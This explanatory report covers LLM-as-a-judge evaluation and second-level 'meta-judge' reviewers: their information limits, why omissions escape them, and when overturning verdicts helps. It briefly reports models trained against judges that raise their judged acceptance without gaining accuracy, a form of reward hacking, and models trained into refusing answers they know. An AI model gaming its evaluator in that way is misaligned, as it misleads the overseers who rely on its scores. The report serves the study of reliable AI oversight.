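# Second-level review of AI judges, and whether it makes automated evaluation more reliable

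## Judges, verdicts and second-level review

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot summarises better than its predecessor, or whether a software agent completed a customer's request, can have another model score the outputs. Researchers call the grading model a judge and the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Judges are much cheaper and faster than human graders, but they make mistakes, so some evaluation pipelines add a second model that checks the judge's decision before anyone relies on it. Researchers call this second model a meta-judge, a second-level judge or a meta-verifier; this report uses "reviewer" for all of them. Whether a reviewer makes the grades more reliable depends on many details, most of all on whether it is given the same information as the judge.

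### How a judge reaches a verdict

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs:

(result, explanation, feedback) = Judge(type, criteria, item, references)

The evaluation type determines whether the judge grades one item alone, compares two, or ranks a list. The criteria can be anything from fluency to factual accuracy, and references, such as an example of a good answer, are optional. The judge's result, or *verdict*, is a label, a score or a preference. The explanation, or *rationale*, gives the written reasons for the verdict. Feedback is advice on improving the item. The *raw evidence* is what the judge graded: the question, the answer or transcript, and any reference material.

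All this fits in a short prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes one for grading a single answer. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, lists factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and asks for a brief explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10, in double brackets so that a program can find it. The paper's prompt for comparing two answers is similar but adds warnings about the order and length of the answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a comparison prompt that hardly differs, so the 2023 wording was still in use two years later. None of these prompts supplies the right answer, so the judge has to know it or work it out.

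Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a judge reaches the wrong verdict, and it makes a good running example. The question asks how much Benjamin paid in total for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but the answer being graded is $295. The judge, an early version of GPT-4, correctly calculates $100, $90 and $90 for the three groups, then writes that these add up to $295 and declares the answer accurate. In the original, the judge was comparing this answer with a rival that gave $115. Without the rival, the record consists of the question, the answer of $295, a rationale with three correct products and one false sum, and the verdict "correct".

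When Zheng and colleagues asked the same model to solve the problem without showing it any answers, it got $280. They attribute its error as a judge to being misled by the answers it was shown. In a test of ten maths questions, each run with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and showing it a solution it had produced independently cut it to 3.

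The 2023 version of GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so these rates are poor evidence about today's judges. But similar errors have appeared since. The GPT-4o judge in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) marked a criminal-law essay item by item and reported a total of 4.60, although its marks added up to 4.80.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Developers use judges to rank systems, and some judging errors don't change the ranking. For example, a judge might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system that is right half the time then gets a judged success rate of 55%, and a new version that is right 60% of the time gets 62%. The measured improvement is seven points instead of ten, but the new version still ranks higher. If the new version is also right only half the time but writes more plausible wrong answers, the judge might accept 30% of those. Its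 judged rate would then be 60%, five points higher than the old version's, with no improvement in accuracy.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the general rule. Write J for the rate at which the judge accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (0.7 in the example above). If both rates are the same for the two versions, the judged gap equals J times the true gap. If they differ, an extra term enters, and for two versions of nearly equal quality that term dominates. Li then looked for it in 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions, each graded by three judges, on software bugs where running the tests settles whether a fix works. Of the 60 combinations, 32 showed a detectable error of this kind. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone declared an upgrade that the tests could not establish. On a customer-service benchmark one judge reversed a nine-point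 gap, because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own reward ignores. (Perhaps the habit deserved a penalty. Li treats the benchmark's rewards as a reference standard and stops short of calling them the truth.)

Judging errors can do more damage when the verdicts serve as the reward in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge deciding which answers earned a reward. One model's 750 training questions included twelve that asked for the capital of a former state and that the model answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions about former-state capitals it had known, and it refused to answer 98% of them. When "I don't know" was blocked, it answered 94% of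 the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals.

That run was an extreme case because its judge was deliberately strict and accepted only about a third of all answers. But Yue and Vance also took a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only its twelve verdicts by hand. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss as a single judge, because the judges shared the same doubt.

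Training also pushes a model towards whatever its judge wrongly accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments with small models doing school arithmetic. In every set-up where Wang logged the judge's acceptance rate, it rose while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

### From model critiques to meta-judges

Researchers were using models to check evaluations slightly before the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" came into use. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and human labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. One of the main tasks they trained the models on was assessing whether a critique was valid and helpful, given the question, the answer and the critique.

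Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced critique against written principles in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they replaced the labels with about ten plain-language principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The cycle repeats with principles drawn at random, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better satisfies a principle, and those choices become the training signal for reinforcement learning. The procedure applies the principles only to answers, not to another judge's verdicts. Anyone who uses them to review verdicts is extending the method and cannot assume that its results carry over.

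Zheng and colleagues made "LLM-as-a-judge" a standard term in 2023 by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) then used "LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge" for a model that compares pairs of its own judgments to produce training data.

By January 2026 there was just enough research on meta-judging for a survey. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes the meta-judge as a judge of judges that can detect flawed reasoning, identify systematic bias and even revise judgments, and calls it a promising direction for more stable and trustworthy evaluation. Its evidence comes mainly from four works. One uses a panel of models to score judgments and discard the weak ones, and reports a gain of more than 15% in precision on 350 judgments. Another tests on two benchmarks whether pooling several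 judges reduces bias, and finds about the same consistency as a single judge and modestly less position bias (the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt). The other two, including Meta-Rewarding, use judgments of judgments to train a better judge rather than to correct verdicts as they come in.

The survey's conclusion is much less favorable to meta-judging than its abstract. Silva and colleagues write there that stacking models has limited value because the models share similar biases, and that meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". They recommend it as a complement to careful evaluation. The conclusion seems a better reading of four works than the abstract, although the survey reports no experiment of its own to support the claim about consistency.

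### What a reviewer reads and what it may do

Two design choices separate one reviewer from another. One is how much of the record it gets to read.

- It may get the label alone. In the bookstore example that is the single word "correct", and there is nothing in it to check.
- It may get the label and the rationale. Now the false sum is in plain view, and a reviewer that can add will catch it without ever seeing the question. GPT-4o's mistaken total on the law essay is an error of the same sort.
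- It may get the full record, meaning the raw evidence along with the verdict and rationale. Then it can work the problem afresh.

In *verdict-only review*, the reviewer may see the judge's rationale but not the raw evidence, which is included in *full-record review*. Suppose the judge in the example had instead misread the price of the history books as $35 and written that $100, $105 and $90 make $295. The sum is correct, so a reviewer that read only the rationale would find a calculation that supports the verdict. Only a reviewer that also had the question could notice that the books cost $30. Full-record review can still miss errors, since the judge also had the full record and made a mistake.

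Silva and colleagues define the meta-judge's input as the prompt, the model's answers and the judge's evaluation, so they survey full-record review. Their results do not necessarily apply to a reviewer that sees only the verdict.

The other choice is what the reviewer may do with its opinion:

- comment, leaving the verdict as it stands;
- filter, discarding verdicts that look weak, which lowers *coverage*, the share of verdicts that remain;
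- send doubtful cases to a human;
- overturn, replacing the judge's verdict with its own.

The panel that showed a precision gain is a filter that scores each judgment and keeps those above a threshold. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, gave its second-level judge the power to decide. Two models extracted data from each study, and where they disagreed about the evidence, a third model, the "second-instance judge", settled the disputed field using both earlier assessments as context. It filled in all but two of the 1,521 disputed fields. It did not review fields on which the first two models agreed, so it could not correct errors they shared.

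A developer can choose what a second-level reviewer reads independently of what power it has over verdicts. Some combinations are unwise, such as letting a model overturn verdicts about answers it has never seen.

Two kinds of review are named for the reviewer's instructions. In *dissenting review*, a model is told to make the best case against the verdict, and in *constitutional review*, it is told to test the verdict against written principles or rules. Neither name specifies what the reviewer reads or what it may do. A dissenter fits most naturally among the reviewers that comment, because it argues one side by design and somebody else has to weigh the argument, but a developer could also let a strong enough dissent cancel the verdict. In constitutional review, the principles determine how much the reviewer needs to read. Checking that the arithmetic in a rationale is correct requires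 only the rationale, while checking that the rationale reports the question accurately also requires the question.

Neither "dissenting review" nor "constitutional review" refers to a standard protocol, so two experiments under the same name may have tested different things. Silva and colleagues sort the field by inputs, outputs, decision criteria and prompting strategies, and their scheme has no entry for either kind of review. The designs most similar to dissenting review are the courtroom designs in *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025). In one example, a model argues that a contract summary misses certain clauses, another defends the summary, and a judge decides between them. Those arguments concern the output and come before any verdict, whereas a dissenting reviewer starts from a verdict that a judge has already given.

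### Two senses of meta-evaluation

The word "meta-evaluation" covers two different activities. In the first, which is what Li and colleagues mean by it, researchers run a judge on items that have trusted labels, usually human ones, and count how often its verdicts match the labels. In the second, a reviewer assesses each of the judge's verdicts.

Measuring a judge against trusted labels shows how often it is right, say 84 times in 100, but not which of its new verdicts are wrong. Second-level review gives an opinion on each verdict, but nobody knows how good those opinions are until the reviewer is also measured against trusted labels. Such labels are starting to appear. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) mentions Counsel, a dataset in which humans labelled critiques written by judges.

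Trusted labels also have problems. A small labelled sample can make a judge look more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that was tuned on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time. The labels may also conflict. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar-exam essay 1, 7 and 8 marks, while three language models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 mark objected that the candidate never cited the decisive section of the law, but another thought the section was implicit in the answer.

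A judge's agreement with itself cannot replace labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites large-scale evaluations in which judges repeated their verdicts with agreement above 0.95 but still showed systematic bias. Self-consistency, which takes the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge, would not remove such a stable bias.

### The basic measures

Take 100 graded answers, of which 20 are wrong according to trusted labels. The numbers are invented.

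| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Answer is right | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the labels, which here is (8 + 76) / 100, or 84%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%, only four percentage points lower.

If the judge is meant to find wrong answers, two other numbers are more informative. *Precision* is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, here 8 of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, here 8 of 20, or 40%. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.50, and falls towards zero if either of them does. Recall addresses a criticism made in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of deployed transaction agents, that the usual reports of agreement with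 humans show whether a judge ranks like a human but not what it misses.

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on which outcome counts as a hit, so an F1 score means little unless that outcome is stated. If the aim is to recognise right answers, the same table gives a precision of 86%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 0.90.

*Chance-corrected agreement* deals with the judge that accepts everything. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

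κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the table that is 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728, so κ = (0.84 − 0.728) / 0.272, or about 0.41. The judge that accepts everything has a κ of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a reliable judge agrees with humans more than 80% of the time and has a κ above 0.6. The judge in the table meets the agreement threshold but not the κ threshold.

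The chance level also matters for published figures. In the best-known result from Zheng and colleagues, which excludes ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choice would score 50%. When ties are counted, agreement between GPT-4 and the experts drops to 66%, and the chance level is 33%.

A reviewer can be scored the same way as a judge, with wrong verdicts in place of wrong answers. The judge in the table gave 16 wrong verdicts, accepting 12 wrong answers and rejecting 4 right ones. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong verdicts that it flags or corrects, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of right verdicts that it flags or overturns. Suppose a reviewer flags 10 of the 16 wrong verdicts and 10 of the 84 right ones, for a catch rate of 62.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 12%. If it overturns the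 verdicts it flags, it corrects 10 and makes another 10 wrong, so accuracy stays at 84%. If it can only filter them out, 74 of the remaining 80 verdicts are right, which raises accuracy to 92.5% at a coverage of 80%.

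## What theory says a reviewer can detect and correct

In the last example, removing the flagged verdicts raised accuracy, but reversing them left it unchanged. So a reviewer's value depends on which mistakes it can detect and on what the pipeline does with the verdicts it flags. Information theory limits what anyone can detect from a judge's report, and a short calculation shows when reversing verdicts corrects more errors than it introduces.

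### The limit on verdict-only review

In verdict-only review, whatever the reviewer learns about the case has come through the judge. Write T for the truth (whether the answer is right), E for the raw evidence, V for the judge's report, meaning the verdict and any rationale, and D for the reviewer's decision. Each depends on the case only through the one before it:

T → E → V → D

The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, states that no step in such a chain can add information about the start of it:

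I(T; D) ≤ I(T; V) ≤ I(T; E)

I(T; V), the *mutual information* between the truth and the report, measures how much reading the report reduces uncertainty, on average, about whether the answer is right. The reviewer's decision can't contain more of this information than the report does, however capable the reviewer is.

The judge in the earlier example misread the price of the history books as $35, so its arithmetic supported the wrong answer of $295. If the books had cost $35, a careful judge would have written an identical report, and the verdict would have been right. A reviewer that sees only the report cannot tell the two cases apart, so whichever decision it makes is wrong for one of them.

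In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) consider a summary of the evidence good enough when two situations share it only if every possible output deserves the same verdict in both. Such a summary can leave out a lot. For the bookstore question, it needs the three prices and three quantities, but not the customer's name.

There is still room for a useful reviewer, because a judge's verdict can be a poor use of what its own report contains. In the original bookstore case the judge wrote down $100, $90 and $90, which is enough to show that $295 is wrong, and then added them incorrectly. A reviewer may also know things the judge doesn't. If a judge writes that an answer correctly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a reviewer that knows about Canberra can correct the verdict without seeing anything else. Neither correction violates the inequality, which limits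 how much a reader with perfect general knowledge could learn from the report. (The limit also disappears if the reviewer has another route to the case, such as a web search or a memory of the test question from its training data.)

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) measures how much information a judge can lose before it writes its verdict, using 64 open-weight judges whose internal activations researchers can inspect. On comparisons designed to mislead the judge, a small classifier that read those activations agreed with humans clearly more often than the judge's own verdicts did. This advantage largely disappeared on rubric tasks where superficial features didn't predict the human labels. The result shows that a wrong verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the judge lacked the information for a better one, but a reviewer that reads only text can't recover that information.

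### Evidence on what missing evidence costs

No published experiment appears to vary only a second-level reviewer's access to the evidence while keeping the judge, its verdicts and the reviewer the same. Kumar and colleagues come closest, but they tested first-level judges, giving the same model the same prompt with and without the source material that an output was supposed to follow.

One of their tests used 1,100 claims from eleven datasets, each with a human label for whether a source document supported it. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they accept, where chance is 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more barely made up for the missing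 document.

In a case from another of their datasets, the question was how much people typically pay to build an extra storey on their home. The system had three retrieved passages to work from and replied that it couldn't work out the cost from them, though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, presumably because declining to guess looks like good behaviour. The same judge flagged the answer when it could also see the passages.

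General knowledge was an unreliable substitute for evidence. On a set of short factual questions, a judge flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to recall its own answer and flag any that differed, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

The benefit of evidence varied across datasets. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. The paper's theory, which it borrows from cybernetics, also predicted the size of the effects poorly. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 specific predictions that they had written down beforehand, and 32 passed. This is because I(T; E) is an upper limit, and the theorem doesn't determine how close a real model gets to it. But the document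 helped in all eleven claim datasets, so the basic finding seems solid.

These figures probably overstate the handicap of a verdict-only reviewer that gets a rationale, since a good rationale quotes some of the evidence. They might be about right for one that gets only the label and the answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares reviewing in the session that produced the output with reviewing in a fresh session. Detection rates were within six percentage points of each other for every type of error, and neither set-up was consistently better. That comparison does not help here, because it varies access to the conversation behind an output, not to the evidence for a verdict.

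Full-record review removes the information limit, but a model can still fail to use evidence it has been shown. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether answers cited internet standards that a newer standard had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. With only this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete register that listed the old document as still in force, Gemini caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

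An ideal reader would have lost nothing, because the documents were still there. The judges did almost as badly when the line stated only that the register recorded no replacement, which was true. When Shah and colleagues labelled the line as an unverified note, or warned that the register was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of its lost catches, but false alarms came back too. A full-record reviewer similarly gets the evidence together with someone else's conclusion. The experiment doesn't show whether it would defer to a judge's verdict as readily as these judges deferred to a register.

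### When the reviewer sees only the label

A reviewer that sees only a bare label can still be useful if it knows the judge's error rates. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured these rates for 14 models that graded feedback on faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the models passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

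Take a judge with exactly those rates, and suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are good.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is good | 384 | 16 | 400 |
| Answer is bad | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Total | 834 | 166 | 1,000 |

The judge is right 534 times, an accuracy of 53.4%. Its rejections are right 90% of the time, but its passes only 46%. A reviewer given these numbers should overturn every pass and keep every rejection. It therefore rejects every answer, which raises accuracy to 60%.

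Nobody would want this improvement, because the reviewer rejects all 400 good answers. The final verdicts are the same for every answer, so they contain no information about which ones are good. The inequality limits information, and accuracy can rise even as information falls to zero. The reviewer also had to know the error rates and the share of good answers, which come from trusted labels on other cases.

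The best policy for a reviewer that sees only the judge's labels depends heavily on the share of good answers. In the data of Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the 40% case is hypothetical. With 7.5% bad answers, the same judge's passes are right 94% of the time and its rejections only 34% of the time, so the reviewer does best by accepting every answer, which raises accuracy from 90.7% to 92.5%. If between about 44% and 86% of answers are good, a pass and a rejection are each more likely to be right than wrong, so the reviewer can't improve accuracy.

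Known error rates are more useful for correcting a system's overall score. If g is the share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

pass rate = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g)

A pass rate of 83.4% therefore gives g = (0.834 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.40, which is the true share, without identifying any wrong verdicts. Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this equation to many systems and judges at once. Using human labels for five systems, they estimated every system's quality to within 1.2 percentage points.

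The 0.21 in the denominator is Li's J, the gap between the judge's two acceptance rates. Dividing by 0.21 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into an error of nearly five points in the estimate. The method also requires the judge's error rates to be the same for every system, but they often differed across Li's coding agents.

### What a rationale reveals and what it hides

A rationale lets the reviewer check whether the verdict follows from the reasons the judge gave. Several kinds of error then become visible:

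- A contradiction. The judge writes that the answer cites no sources, and later praises its sources.
- A skipped criterion. The rubric asks for accuracy and completeness, but the judge discusses only accuracy. The reviewer needs the rubric to notice this, and some of the systems that Silva and colleagues survey do give it to the meta-judge.
- A misapplied rule. The rubric deducts a mark for each missing citation, and the judge counts three missing citations but deducts one mark.
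- A score that doesn't follow from the reasons, such as the false sum in the bookstore example.

Judges do make errors of this kind. In one experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. They sometimes picked a side although the evidence was mixed and their instructions allowed a verdict that picked neither. In most of these cases, the judge's own list included the evidence against the side it picked, though the shares were lower for two open-weight judges (27 of 58 and 13 of 37). A reviewer could catch such a mistake by reading only the list and the verdict. But the prompt asked for the list, and an ordinary rationale might not have mentioned the opposing evidence.

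A reviewer can't tell from the rationale alone whether the judge omitted, misquoted or invented evidence. In the bookstore case, each of these errors can produce a consistent rationale. A judge that misquotes the price of the history books can reach $295 with correct arithmetic, as above. So can a judge that invents a $15 delivery charge, because $100, $90, $90 and $15 add up to $295. If the answer were $190, a judge could pass it by leaving out the philosophy books. A reviewer might find the delivery charge suspicious, but it can't know whether the question mentioned one.

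Kumar and colleagues tested a consistency check of this sort on answers, again at the first level. They gave a judge that couldn't see the source a tool for detecting contradictions within an answer. The share of human-marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, by the more generous of their two scoring methods, while false positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The tool made the judge flag fewer errors but couldn't help it find the real ones, because those contradicted the source rather than other parts of the answer.

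If the pipeline still has the raw evidence, a reviewer can find some of the hidden errors with little computation. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) require models to support each finding with a quotation, then use ordinary code to check whether the quotation appears in the cited passage. This check catches invented and altered quotations without another model call, but it can't show that the quotation supports the finding or that the judge quoted everything relevant.

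A longer report is not necessarily more informative either. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) studies a meta-evaluator that decides whether an assistant or its grader was right. The grader's feedback included four fields that classified the supposed error, one of which only declared that the error was real. Removing all four changed the meta-evaluator's reasoning, but accuracy changed significantly in only 3 of 63 comparisons, and all three were improvements. Rationales can also leave out the cue that drove the model's answer, as earlier studies cited in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found, and no format fixes this.

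### Why omissions are the hardest case

A reviewer with access to the evidence can catch a misquotation by looking up the quoted text, but an omission gives it nothing to look up. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) presents a general result of this kind about lists. A reviewer with a perfect oracle for whether any item it names belongs on a list can remove every invalid entry. But it can't certify that the list is complete unless it names every possible candidate or has an independent guarantee of completeness, such as the number of entries there should be.

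Such a count helps but doesn't repair the list. If the reviewer has the total of ten books that Benjamin bought, and the judge's rationale covers eight, it can tell that two are missing but not what they cost. The result still allows a reviewer to notice an omission if it happens to think of the missing item. The paper adds that a reviewer that suggests possible missing items can introduce new errors.

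*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how badly judges do at this in practice, using clinical notes. Some doctors now use AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a judge may then compare the note with the transcript. The researchers, who work at the evaluation company Composo, built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Of the pairs used for evaluation, 293 had a fact removed from one note and 202 had a statement added or altered. The researchers then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so a judge that guessed at random would be expected to score 0.5.

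Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Even the best design needed the intact version of a note for comparison. Without it, the judge flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, a difference small enough to be noise.

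The judges had the whole transcript, so the data-processing inequality can't explain these misses. Fox and colleagues think the problem is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. A pipeline that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt with the same procedure and more room for reasoning caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

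The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When a model had to answer "present" or "absent" for each fact, the result was 0.786.

The size of the gap should be treated with caution, because most of the judges ran without any reasoning and gave short answers. More reasoning alone raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A judge from a second model family also did somewhat better on single notes, but its paired scores showed the same asymmetry, with about 0.95 on added or altered statements and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. The asymmetry may be specific to models, since Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians missed most errors but caught omissions about as often as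 factual mistakes. However, that study used a different task, and Fox and colleagues ran no human baseline of their own.

A verdict-only reviewer has little chance of catching an omission that the judge missed. Suppose the note leaves out a patient's allergy, and the judge misses this and writes that the transcript supports every statement in the note. That rationale is true, but nothing in it points to the allergy. If the judge must instead report on each fact in turn, the reviewer can see which facts the judge considered and whether the verdict matches the findings, but still can't see any fact the judge left off the list.

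### When overturning verdicts pays

Detection is only half of the problem, since a reviewer that overturns verdicts also breaks some that were right. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy, *r* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. With two possible labels, overturning a wrong verdict always corrects it. The reviewer then corrects a share (1 − a)r of all verdicts and spoils a share af, so

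change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − af

This is positive only if

r / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the judge is right. An equivalent and perhaps more intuitive condition is that more than half of the verdicts the reviewer flags must be wrong. The better the judge, the harder this is:

| Judge's accuracy | r / f must exceed | Catch rate needed if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.6 | 8% |
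| 84% | 5.25 | 26% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 96% | 24 | 120% |

The last entry is impossible to achieve. If a judge is right 96% of the time, a reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate lowers accuracy even if it catches every error. In the earlier example with an 84% accurate judge, overturning verdicts didn't change accuracy because the reviewer's ratio was exactly 5.25, the break-even value in the second row.

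Suppose a judge is 90% accurate, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also wrongly flags 10% of its correct verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the reviewer flags 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. Overturning all 140 fixes 50 errors but introduces 90 new ones, so accuracy drops from 90% to 86%.

Sending those 140 verdicts to a reliable human instead corrects the 50 errors without introducing new ones, which raises accuracy to 95%. Checking 140 random verdicts would raise accuracy by an expected 1.4 points, compared with 5 here. The judge is right on 90 of the 140 flagged cases, or 64%, so any human who does better than that on those cases improves the result. These cases may be harder than average, so the human's usual accuracy may not apply. Discarding the flagged verdicts leaves 860, of which 810 are right, or about 94%.

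Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, published the same decomposition for *self-correction*, in which a model reconsiders its own answer. They call the share of right answers that the model keeps its confidence level, CL, and the share of wrong answers that it corrects its critique score, CS. Accuracy after self-correction is then

accuracy after = accuracy before × CL + (1 − accuracy before) × CS

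Substituting 1 − f for CL and r for CS gives the overturning rule. Yang and colleagues measured CL and CS for eleven models on several benchmarks. The models are now old, but two of the results on school mathematics, shown in the first two rows below, illustrate the rule well.

The other two rows are from Pavlíček and colleagues, who tested a more elaborate second stage on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. In their "Tribunal", two model roles propose findings for and against a claim, another model audits them, and code either derives a verdict, which replaces the judge's, or abstains. The Tribunal reads the same evidence as the judge but never sees the judge's verdict, so it is closer to a second judgment than a review, though the arithmetic of replacement is the same. The catch rates and ratios here are calculated from the published counts.

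| Second stage | Accuracy before | r | f | r / f | r / f needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-correction | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 | +2.7 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, self-correction | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 points |
| Tribunal with a 9-billion-parameter judge | 62.0% | 14.0% | 3.8% | 3.7 | 1.6 | +3.0 points |
| Tribunal with a 27-billion-parameter judge | 52.0% | 19.4% | 5.1% | 3.8 | 1.1 | +6.7 points |

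The two GPT models had nearly the same ratio of catches to false alarms. Self-correction helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and hurt GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo had fewer errors to correct. The Tribunal also had about the same ratio with both judges and helped the weaker one more. The larger model was the weaker judge here because it so often made no decision. If the Tribunal had the same catch and false-alarm rates with a judge that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about two points. The rates would probably change too, since a better judge's remaining errors tend to be harder to catch, and a second model may well share them.

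The gain for the smaller judge is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from zero to six points. Fact-checking verdicts had four possible labels, so rejecting a wrong verdict didn't guarantee a right one. The Tribunal changed the smaller judge's outcome on 34 claims. It corrected 16, made 7 correct outcomes wrong, and replaced one wrong outcome with another in the remaining 11. For tasks like this, *r* must include only the errors the reviewer corrects.

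Telling a reviewer to be more critical can make it correct more wrong answers, but also spoil more right ones. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on three benchmarks. Compared with asking the question again, a prompt to look for errors raised the average share of wrong answers corrected from 29% to 49% and the share of right answers spoiled from 9% to 32%. The ratio of the first rate to the second therefore fell from about 3.2 to 1.5. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates. Fine-tuning the model on examples of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones improved both rates at once, which no prompt reliably did.

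Developers can also apply the overturning rule separately to each label, which reveals differences that the judge's overall accuracy would conceal. When 40% of answers are good, the judge that passes 96% of good answers and catches 25% of bad ones is wrong on more than half of its passes. Among those passes, r / f only has to exceed 0.85, so even random overturning would help slightly. Among the rejections, the ratio has to exceed 9.4, so it would make sense to let the reviewer overturn passes but not rejections. If only 7.5% of answers are bad, the thresholds become about 16 for passes and 0.5 for rejections, and the reviewer should be able to overturn rejections but not passes.

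The rule also explains why missing evidence does so much harm when a reviewer has power over verdicts. On one set of news summaries, the judge in Kumar and colleagues' experiments flagged 93% of the erroneous sentences without the source article, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the erroneous sentences and 31% of the correct ones. A reviewer with the error rates seen without the article could improve a judge's accuracy only if that judge was right less than 54% of the time. With the article, the limit would be about 73%.

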